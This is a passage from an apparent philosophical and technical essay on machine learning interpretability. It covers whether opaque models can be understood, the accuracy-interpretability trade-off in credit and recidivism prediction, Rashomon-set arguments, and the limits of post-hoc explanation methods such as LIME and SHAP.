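They also reject Sullivan's analogy with factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing which method it uses, because she knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparably short description of what a trained network calculates. Nobody can list all its answers either, because even black-and-white images of only 28 by 28 pixels allow $2^{784}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{236}$.

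Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that a model can explain something only if it succeeds for the right reasons. Suppose doctors tend to put a ruler next to suspicious moles before photographing them, and the melanoma network has learned to look for rulers. The evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer would be just as strong, but it would have nothing to do with the network's predictions. To find out whether the network is properly linked to the disease, researchers have to know something about how it works. Räz and Beisbart therefore think that link uncertainty and understanding of the model can't be neatly separated. They accept that people can use poorly understood networks to make predictions and find hypotheses worth testing, but they regard this as a weak form of understanding.

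Sullivan later clarified her position in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics. She says that people must know a model's general goal, and that the other details they need depend on what they want to understand. For example, a subway passenger needs to know which stations are connected, but the colour of the map doesn't matter. She also accepts that knowing which features are important in a model can help reduce link uncertainty, but she maintains that researchers settle most such questions with outside evidence and by comparing models.

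Sullivan and her critics thus disagree less than they first seem to. In the ruler example, both could agree that researchers need to know whether the network relies on the ruler. Researchers could find out by removing the rulers from the photographs and running the network again. A scientist may therefore need to know a particular fact about a network without needing to understand the whole network.

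### Reasons and grounds to contest a decision

Testing is less useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision about herself. Suppose the lender proves that 95% of its model's decisions are correct. An applicant it refused still can't tell whether her refusal is among the other 5%, and the figure gives her nothing to dispute. Many people also think that an institution owes reasons to those whose lives its decisions affect, even where the law doesn't require it to give them. This is a moral claim, so evidence that the model is accurate can't refute it.

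How much she needs to understand about the model depends on her complaint. Seeing her data is enough to correct a mistake in it, and the lender can check whether her postcode mattered by running the model again with a different one. If she complains that the lender ignored her being in hospital when she missed a payment, she needs to know which facts the model takes into account. She needs a fuller account of how the model works if she wants to argue that it weighs the facts unreasonably, for example by treating one missed payment as worse than years of low income.

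The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan have to be the ones that affected the model's decision. If the lender blames an applicant's missed payments when they made no difference, she may clear up her record and be refused again for the same hidden reason.

Grote doubts that explanations tailored to patients are the best way to help them make informed choices, because interpreting statistics and charts would burden them too much. He would rather they get general information about how the system works from doctors or consent forms. Patients can then rely partly on their doctor's understanding, provided the doctor understands the system well enough to answer their questions.

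### The comparison with human deciders

Human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer can't inspect the processes in her own brain, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations. London made the same point about doctors, whose judgement relies on associations they often can't put into words. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) therefore argued that people who demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans may be applying a double standard.

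Grote reports a reply by Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022). They argue that technical systems malfunction because people make poor design choices, and that others must be able to examine the technical details to correct these mistakes. This is a good reason for engineers and auditors to want access to a model's workings, but it doesn't show that an applicant or a patient needs the same access.

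Giving a reason for a decision lets other people check the decision, as well as telling them what the decision-maker was thinking. If a loan officer says she refused an application because of two missed payments, her manager can check the payments, ask whether they justify a refusal and compare the case with others. If the reason is bad, the manager can overturn the decision without knowing anything about the officer's brain. A model that returns only a score gives the manager nothing comparable to examine.

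In some ways, models are easier to examine than people. A lender can run the same application through a model twice and change only the applicant's sex, whereas a loan officer would remember the first version. But a faulty model can do more damage than a biased officer, because it may apply the same mistake to every applicant.

Insisting that applicants be able to follow every step of a model's calculation can fairly be called a double standard, since no loan officer could meet that requirement. But people already expect loan officers to give true and relevant reasons that the applicant can challenge, so demanding the same of a model is not a double standard.

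## Whether a simpler model could do the job

The lender's ensemble of 500 trees is hard to follow, and an applicant it refuses has good reason to want an explanation. But if a scorecard predicted defaults just as well, the lender could use that instead, and nobody would need a tool to approximate the ensemble. Premise 3, that no interpretable model would do the job well enough, rules this out. Where premise 3 is false, the need for a post-hoc method comes from the lender's choice to use a complex model. The applicant didn't make that choice, and she still needs an explanation of the model that refused her, even if the lender could have used a simpler one.

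### The supposed trade-off

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he called this the Occam Dilemma. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, make the idea measurable. They look for the model $m$ that solves

$$\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of available models, $c(m)$ is the model's error, $\mathcal{L}(m)$ measures how hard the model is to interpret (for a tree, this might be the number of tests), and $\ell$ is the limit the user sets on $\mathcal{L}(m)$. If a tree with 5 tests has a 20% error rate and the best tree of any size has a 17% error rate, a limit of 5 raises the error by three percentage points. On other data, the limit may not raise the error at all.

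Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability always requires giving up accuracy. She argues that complex models often do no better than simple ones on well-prepared tables of meaningful features, such as age or missed payments. She also criticises a diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, because it wasn't drawn from any data.

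*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models he knew were too simple. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that an additive model can capture but a linear one can't. Breiman's own tree-building program, CART, uses rules of thumb for splitting and pruning instead of searching for the best tree overall, so its mediocre accuracy left open whether a small, accurate tree existed. Rudin says newer programs find such trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

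Rudin also argues that interpretable models can improve accuracy. Her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by showing interpretable models to the power engineers, whose comments exposed errors in the data. This is a strong reason to use interpretable models during development, but a weaker reason to use one in the finished system, because anyone could train a complex model on the corrected data. However, Rudin reports that the team's most accurate models were sparse.

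### Three rules for predicting arrest

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

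An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of misclassified people}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the data. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS proved in under a minute that no other list scored better, using theorems that let it skip most of the possible lists.

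According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret model with more than 130 factors. Neither is very accurate. The computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on data from the same county, compared with about 67% for a linear model using only age and the number of previous convictions.

Rudin's own description of COMPAS weakens the comparison as evidence about complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she says its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows only that a short public model can replace a long secret one. The other studies she cites are more relevant to premise 3, because they compared interpretable methods with standard machine learning methods. The two predicted recidivism about equally well for many types of crime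 and several definitions of reoffending.

### The credit-scoring challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that ended up testing premise 3. FICO released data on applications for home equity credit lines and asked entrants to predict who would repay and to explain the predictions. Rudin says entrants were told to build a black box and explain it afterwards. At least two teams built interpretable models instead.

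*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes IBM's entry, which consisted of two rules with three conditions each. The rules were right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The entry won first place in FICO's empirical evaluation, in which data scientists saw the explanations without the predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed the other 30%. That scoring favours models a person can run by hand, so the prize is weak evidence of whether the rules would help a refused applicant.

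*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes another entry, which won a separate prize. The model sorts 23 features into ten groups, one of which covers the length of someone's credit history. A small scorecard for each group produces a risk of default, and the model combines the ten risks in a weighted sum. The designers also built in common-sense rules, such as that a longer credit history can never raise the predicted risk.

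*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compares this model with others on the FICO data, in which about half the borrowers default. The scorecards divide each feature into ranges, so the comparison includes two versions of most of the other models, one trained on these ranges and one on the original numbers:

| Model | Accuracy with ranges | Accuracy with original numbers |
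|---|---|---|
| Ten scorecards combined | 73.8% | – |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Single tree (CART) | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |
| Six neural networks | 70.5–73.1% | 67.4–69.9% |

XGBoost and random forests each combine many decision trees. The interpretable model scored highest, but its lead over XGBoost was much smaller than the variation between test samples, which was about two points for each model. The interpretable model's designers also ran the comparison. XGBoost chooses its own cut-off points, so it is surprising that ready-made ranges improved its score by more than two points, and it may have needed more careful tuning. But IBM's team independently put the best accuracy at about 74%, so there seems to have been little room for a complex model to do better.

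Whether the two IBM rules do the job "well enough" depends on how much two percentage points of accuracy matter. Over 10,000 applications, that difference means about 200 more wrong predictions. A lender might reasonably reject the two short rules for that reason and still accept the ten scorecards, which take longer to read but apparently lose no accuracy.

### Why a simple model might exist

A few successes don't show how often an accurate simple model is waiting to be found. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a mathematical reason to expect one. They start from an observation of Breiman's, that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after the film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within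 a chosen tolerance of the best:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $\hat{L}$ is a model's error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model in the class with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is the tolerance. If $\hat{L}$ is the share of wrong predictions and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that is in the set.

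Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good, so the ratio is 1%. Suppose also that 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and that they are spread through the class as if someone had drawn them at random. The chance that a given simple model isn't good is 99%, and the chance that none of them is good is about

$$0.99^{526} \approx 0.005$$

There is a more than 99% chance that at least one simple model is also good. If only one model in the class were good, the chance that it was among the 526 simple ones would be about half a percent. The same reasoning explains why Rudin expects the trade-off to disappear when the Rashomon set is large.

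Real simple models aren't a random draw, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. They replace the random draw with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model that gives similar outputs, and a small change in a model's outputs must cause only a small change in its error. Without the first condition, the simple models may all give outputs unlike those of the good models. Without the second, a simple model may give nearly the same outputs as a good one and still be bad. When both conditions hold, a wide enough Rashomon set must contain simple models, and a wider one contains more of them.

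Practitioners usually can't check whether these conditions hold, and they can't measure the set of models that will do well on future data. Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing several different kinds of algorithm as an indirect check. If they reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for an interpretable model is worth the effort. The FICO results fit this pattern.

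This argument doesn't guarantee a readable model, for two reasons. First, a large number of good models could all be near-copies of each other, such as neural networks with slightly different weights, in a small region that may contain nothing simple. Second, "simple" in the calculation above means only that a model belongs to a smaller class. A linear model with 10,000 features belongs to a much smaller class than a deep network with the same inputs, but few people would call it readable.

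### The effect of noise

The argument does not explain why Rashomon sets should be large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces their size to randomness in the outcomes. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on things that no application form records, such as whether she will lose her job next year, so two applicants with identical forms may have different outcomes.

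A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of cases and another about 12%. Now flip 20% of the outcomes at random. A model with error rate $e$ now has the error rate

$$e' = 0.8e + 0.2(1 - e)$$

because it is wrong when it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or when it was right before and the outcome flipped. The two error rates become 26% and 27.2%, so the gap between the models shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. The results also become more erratic. In a test on 1,000 cases, the typical sampling error for the better model rises from about 0.9 points to 1.4. The second model is still worse, but it has become much harder to tell.

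Semenova and colleagues argue that noise in the data leads people towards simpler models. Noise makes the errors more variable, so complex models that fit the training data closely do worse on new data. Analysts notice this when they test their models and restrict themselves to a simpler class. The share of models that are nearly as good as the best one, called the Rashomon ratio, is larger in that class, so there is a better chance of finding an even simpler model that also does well. In experiments with decision trees on four datasets, the best depth fell as the researchers added noise. On 19 datasets, simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios.

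This gives a technical reason to expect interpretable models to do well in criminal justice, medicine and lending, where people also have moral reasons to want them. But this reason depends on how much data there is. Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training error and true error. Its main term is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the variability of the errors and $n$ is the number of cases, so four times as much data offsets twice as much variability. A hospital with 500 patients may gain nothing from a complex model, while a credit bureau with 50 million records might use one to find real patterns that a short list of rules would miss.

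### When a small tree can match a complex model

A different approach is to take a complex function and ask whether any small tree could match it. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, start with a target, which is any function that answers yes or no, such as a trained neural network. They then fix the simple tests that a tree may use, and measure the tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of tests on any path. They prove that every combination of a target and a set of tests falls into exactly one of three cases. In these examples, the target says "yes" to points inside a circle of radius 1:

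| What trees can achieve | Example |
|---|---|
| On some data, no tree gets as close to the target as one might want. | The tests ask only how high up a point is. They can't separate a point inside the circle from one beside it at the same height. |
| Some tree gets as close as one wants on any data, but no limit on depth holds for all data. | The tests ask which side of a straight line a point is on. The more the data crowd around the edge of the circle, the more lines a tree needs. |
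| A single depth is enough for all data and any accuracy. | The tests are the same, but no data fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle. A polygon that fits in the ring separates "yes" from "no" perfectly. |

In the last example, the tree's depth depends on the width of the ring. If the ring extends from radius 1 to 1.1, an octagon fits inside it, and a tree can check the eight sides one at a time. If the ring extends only to 1.01, the polygon needs 23 sides.

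Bressan and colleagues prove that if the required accuracy puts any limit on the depth a tree needs, then one fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy, provided the set of tests is simple enough in a technical sense. This rules out intermediate cases, such as targets for which a tree needs one more test each time the permitted error halves.

The choice of tests can decide which case applies. A tree needed at least 198 tests to represent the rule that says "yes" when *y* is greater than *x*, for whole numbers up to 100. If *x* and *y* can be any real numbers, a tree of any fixed depth will get some cases wrong unless it can test the difference *y* − *x*.

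Bressan and colleagues call the targets in the last row of the table interpretable, but a fixed depth can be enormous. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a tree that checks every pixel can reproduce any classifier exactly, with a depth of at most 784. By this definition, every neural network that classifies these images is interpretable, even though the tree could have $2^{784}$ leaves. The theory also doesn't cover how much data and computing time finding a suitable tree would take. It can therefore rule out small trees for some targets, but it can't show that a person could read the trees for the others.

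### Tables of meaningful features

Premise 3 is weakest for tables like the lender's. Someone has already chosen meaningful columns, such as the number of missed payments, so a few tests or curves can capture much of the useful information in the data. The outcomes are also often noisy, which leaves less for a complex model to learn.

Rudin goes further, writing in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that they can't. This is too strong as a claim about tables in general. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* on TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It predicted more accurately than carefully tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows. The result doesn't refute her narrower claim about noisy problems, because the test tables weren't chosen for their noise and the rival methods weren't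 the optimised trees and additive models she recommends. But TabPFN uses information from outside the table, and the Rashomon argument doesn't cover what a model could gain from that.

The lender can find out whether a simpler model would do for a particular table by training both kinds and comparing them on new applicants. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The comparison is difficult because finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, choosing sensible constraints takes knowledge of the field, and many organisations have nobody trained to do either. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is persuasive for bail or cancer treatment, but less so for a shop predicting next week's sales.

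### Images and language

Premise 3 is much stronger for images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a short list of tests on pixels can't recognise a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields, and attributes this to the absence of noise, since the correct label for a given picture, such as "chair", never varies.

That explanation suits images better than language. A language model predicts the next word, and many different words could follow "She opened the". The next word is as uncertain as many medical outcomes, yet large networks predict it far better than simple models do. Noise probably matters less here than the enormous amount of text developers have and the way a word's meaning depends on the words around it, as in "not bad".

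For images, Rudin proposes making part of the network interpretable. She describes networks with a *prototype layer*, which her colleagues trained to identify birds. During training, the network learns typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. A user can see that the network labelled a bird a sparrow because its head resembled the prototype, and this is how the network actually reached its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

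This is an improvement over a network that returns only a label. But the network also learns what counts as similar, in layers as opaque as before. If it matched two heads because both photographs had a green background, the user would see two matching heads and might not suspect the background. Someone who wants to know which features the network treats as similar still has to test it by changing the photographs, which is a post-hoc method in the broad sense.

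In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a more radical attempt for language. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. Each unit in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, but in these *weight-sparse* transformers it connects to only a few. The researchers then gave the models small tasks and removed every part that a task didn't need, until the remaining mechanism was small enough to understand.

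One task was to finish a piece of Python code by closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The mechanism found in the model has one unit that responds to any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later step uses the first unit to find where the quotation began and the second to copy the right kind of mark. Here a person can follow the model's own calculation from input to output.

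The researchers estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Larger models improved the balance between ability and readability, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models use. They also interpreted only the mechanisms for a few narrow tasks, one at a time, rather than a whole model.

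A company that needs a general-purpose assistant can't yet replace its language model with one that people can read. But it may not need a language model for every task that involves text. To send customers' complaints to the right department, for example, it could test whether a linear model that counts words is accurate enough. If so, people could look up the weight the model gives each word.

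## Whether post-hoc methods can explain complex models

A company that can't replace its language model with a readable one may still have to understand it. Premise 4 of the argument is that a post-hoc explanation method supplies this understanding. Some critics reply that the explanations differ from the models they describe, and others that even correct explanations leave people knowing too little.

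### The fidelity argument

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agreed with the original model in every case, it would be equal to that model, and people could use it instead. If it agrees in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. If a lender sent such explanations to 1,000 applicants, the explanation model would disagree with the lender's model about roughly 100 of them, and no applicant could tell whether they were in that group. Rudin concludes that the applicants couldn't trust the explanations, and so couldn't trust the black box either.

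Unlike the applicants, the lender can run both models on each application and withhold the explanation when they disagree. That would deal with the 100 cases, but it would not answer Rudin's objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS, which is that two models can make nearly the same predictions from different features. She would rather call such explanation models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

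The claim that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model redundant applies only to explanations that can replace the whole model, which exact sufficient reasons cannot do. Even when an explanation does make the model redundant, the method that produced it may still have been needed. If a program turned an unreadable network into an equivalent three-line rule, the lender could discard the network only because it had used the program.

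Rudin also objects that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. In her example, the saliency map for why a network might label a picture a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might label the same picture a transverse flute. Both maps may be right about which parts of the picture the network used, but a user still doesn't know how it used them. Greater fidelity wouldn't help, because the maps don't contain that information. Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem.

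### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME and similar methods against the charge that they offer rationalisations instead of explanations. He sets out the charge as an argument:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the original model.
2. The explanation model is imperfectly faithful to the original.
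3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn much from models that have both features. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules took up no space and didn't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both but is harder to use. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the pressures given by the two equations differ by less than half a percent. In a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11% higher than the van der Waals equation does. Students who learn the ideal gas law still gain some understanding of gases, and Fleisher thinks its false assumptions are part of the reason.

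He describes three ways in which false assumptions help. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can mark a factor as unimportant by setting its effect to zero, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. They can also remove factors that do matter, so that one pattern stands out. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain how vampire bats could have evolved to feed blood to other bats that have failed to find any. Neither assumption is true of real bats, but they make it easier to see that sharing has long-run benefits.

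Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its linear models are simple, and its pictures grey out the regions that made little difference. It also concentrates on small changes to the input, the kind a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make. In a well-known example, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer could learn this from LIME even though the classifier wasn't linear.

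This is a good reply to the claim that such methods can't provide understanding even in principle. It doesn't show that they usually do, and Fleisher doesn't claim that they do. He acknowledges that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare now. He wants people to judge explanation models as they judge scientific models, by how well they predict and how well the evidence supports them.

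By that standard, the gas law has an advantage over a typical LIME explanation. Chemists know roughly when the law fails, but a refused loan applicant who receives a list of weighted features doesn't know how much her circumstances could change before the list stopped applying. She can't learn this from the list alone, though the lender could find out by running its model on altered applications.

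An explanation that is faithful to the model may still be wrong about the world. Oh (2026) points out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* that researchers can check a model's predictions against outcomes, and an explanation against the model, without testing whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. For example, a faithful explanation of the pneumonia network would presumably have listed asthma as lowering the risk of death.

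### Measuring what an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what the recipient of an explanation can infer from it alone. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. For example, $\mathcal{F}$ might contain every decision tree with at most three tests on a path, or every tree of any depth.

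The recipient then sees the model's prediction for one case, $x_0$. This rules out every function that gives a different prediction for that case and leaves

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{ g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \}$$

where $f$ is the actual model. Next she sees the explanation, $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, which rules out every function that would have had a different one:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{ g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0) \}$$

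Günther and colleagues call an explanation trivial if it rules out nothing. "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly faithful but trivial, so fidelity alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

Ruling out a few odd functions isn't much use either. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation *informative* only if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ has a lower Rademacher complexity than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

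$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i \, g(x_i) \right]$$

To calculate $R_n$, one draws $n$ cases at random and assigns each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin toss. One then finds the function in the class that best fits these labels, measured by the average of label times output. $R_n$ is the average of this best fit over many draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 for a class that can fit any labels and 0 for a class with only one function, because each of that function's outputs is as likely to be multiplied by +1 as by −1.

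Explanations called *anchors* show how the measure works. An anchor is a rule that covers the case being explained, given with its precision, the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision. Suppose a lender's model has refused an applicant. She gets the anchor "everyone with an income below 30,000 and more than one missed payment is refused", which has a precision of 100% and covers a tenth of all applicants. Before she saw it, the model could have been a decision tree of any depth, as far as she knew.

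When $n = 1$ and there is no anchor, some tree fits whichever label the coin gives, so the complexity is 1. With the anchor, no remaining tree accepts an applicant who falls under the rule. In 5% of draws, the applicant falls under the rule and gets the label "accept", so the best fit is 0 instead of 1. This lowers the complexity to 0.95, so the anchor is informative.

If the precision is 99%, the anchor is not informative. The rule now has exceptions, and a tree of unlimited depth can make any particular applicant one of them by giving her a tiny leaf of her own. The complexity therefore stays at 1.

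This verdict is surprising because the 99% rule seems useful. An auditor who picked someone at random from the people the rule covers could be 99% confident that the model would refuse that person. The measure doesn't capture this because it depends on whether some possible function could fit any given sample of people, not on what happens to most people. Günther and colleagues conclude that unless a developer guarantees a simple model or a stable explanation, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current explanations of this kind. This conclusion goes further than their theorems, which show only that the explanation doesn't reduce the possible models' ability to fit random labels.

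### What makes explanations informative

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to four kinds of explanation. A *gradient* gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes very slightly. A *counterfactual* is an altered input that gets a different decision.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | Any differentiable function | The model's slope is limited and can't change too quickly |
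| **Counterfactual** | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or no closer input gets a different decision |
| **SHAP** | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| **Anchor with precision below 100%** | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of default for an applicant with an income of 40,000, and the gradient is −2 percentage points per extra thousand of income. If the model could be any differentiable function, its slope might be −2 at exactly 40,000 and +50 a few cents higher. The applicant therefore couldn't use the gradient to infer anything about her predicted risk at any other income.

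Limiting the slope alone doesn't solve this. Suppose she knows the slope never exceeds 3 points per thousand in either direction. Her risk at 50,000 could then be anything from 10% to 70%. The gradient hardly narrows this range, because the slope could still jump from −2 to +3 within a few cents.

A limit on how fast the slope changes, called a curvature bound, makes the difference. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of the feature, then

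$$\bigl| f(x) - f(x_0) - f'(x_0)(x - x_0) \bigr| \le \frac{\beta}{2}(x - x_0)^2$$

The left side is the error from extending the gradient in a straight line. Let $\beta$ be 0.1 points per thousand, for each thousand of income. Extending the line to 50,000 gives a risk of 40 − 20 = 20%, with an error of at most $0.05 \times 10^2 = 5$ points, so her risk at 50,000 is between 15% and 25%, instead of between 10% and 70%. For a rise of 30,000 the possible error would be 45 points, so the gradient is useful only near her current income.

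SHAP can also fail in this way, even though it averages the model's predictions over many other cases. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its predictions for cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. If features vary continuously, almost nobody has exactly her income or debt. A deep tree can therefore treat everyone else in any way and use tiny leaves to keep her SHAP values the same. This proof doesn't carry over directly to features with few possible values, such as the number of missed payments. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative if the possible models are constant on the cells of a known grid and $n$ is large enough.

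SHAP can be uninformative even when features don't interact. This happens in additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution for the applicant, but that gives only the height of each curve at one point, and the curve can jump anywhere else.

### Complex models and ignorant recipients

In these theorems, complexity is a property of the class of functions the model might be, not of the model itself. The lender's scorecard, with six coefficients, is simple. But if the lender keeps it secret and an applicant has no idea what kind of model it is, a gradient is uninformative to her. If the lender then tells her that the score is linear, she can work out the whole scorecard from the same gradient and her own score, even though the scorecard is no simpler than before.

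At the other extreme, an engineer has every parameter of a deep network. Only one function is consistent with what she knows, so every explanation is trivial by definition, yet she may understand very little about the network. Günther and colleagues measure missing information about which function the model is, but she already has that information and can't make sense of it. They say that their results also apply to developers who want to debug their own models. This is true of a developer who relies only on the explanation, but the engineer can also run the model on new inputs, change its parameters and look inside it.

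The theorems are therefore strongest as an objection to explanations sent to outsiders. They are less relevant to the situation in premise 1, where someone has full access to the model and still doesn't understand it.

### Two models with the same SHAP values

An informative explanation can still leave the recipient's question unanswered. Take two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. One model, $f$, predicts 1 when exactly one of the features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The other is

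$$g = 0.5 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) - 0.5(x_2 - 0.5)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction of $f$ | Prediction of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both models predict 1 for the case (1, 0), and both have an average prediction of 0.5. SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features. In $f$, learning either feature first doesn't change the expected prediction, and learning the other then raises it by 0.5. Each feature therefore contributes 0 in one order and 0.5 in the other, which averages to 0.25. In $g$, each feature adds 0.25 in either order, so both models have the same SHAP values.

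Someone who has only the prediction and these values can't tell the two models apart. But if both of her features changed to give (0, 1), $f$ would still predict 1 and $g$ would predict 0.

The values do rule out many models. For example, a model that always predicts 1 would have SHAP values of 0 and 0. The SHAP formula implies that the predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must be equal, and if both are $a$, the prediction for (0, 1) must be $1 - 2a$. The explanation therefore reduces three unknown predictions to one unknown, $a$. But $a$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the prediction for (0, 1) can still be anything from 0 to 1, and the SHAP values don't help her if that was the case she wanted to know about.

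### Feature attribution and random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about questions of this kind, for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over some baseline. A method is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained.

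Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. They require the user to have a good chance of answering correctly for every model that fits either hypothesis. Their main result is that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it easily is for neural networks, a user who relies on a complete and linear method can't in general do better than random guessing.

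For example, suppose a model whose only feature is income predicts a 20% default risk for an applicant who earns 40,000, and its average prediction is 30%. Completeness requires income's contribution to equal the applicant's prediction minus the average, which is −10 percentage points. The contribution is the same whether the predicted risk rises, falls or stays level just above 40,000, so the applicant can't use it to decide whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk.

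Users often draw conclusions that this result doesn't support. A positive contribution doesn't in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a contribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect on the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

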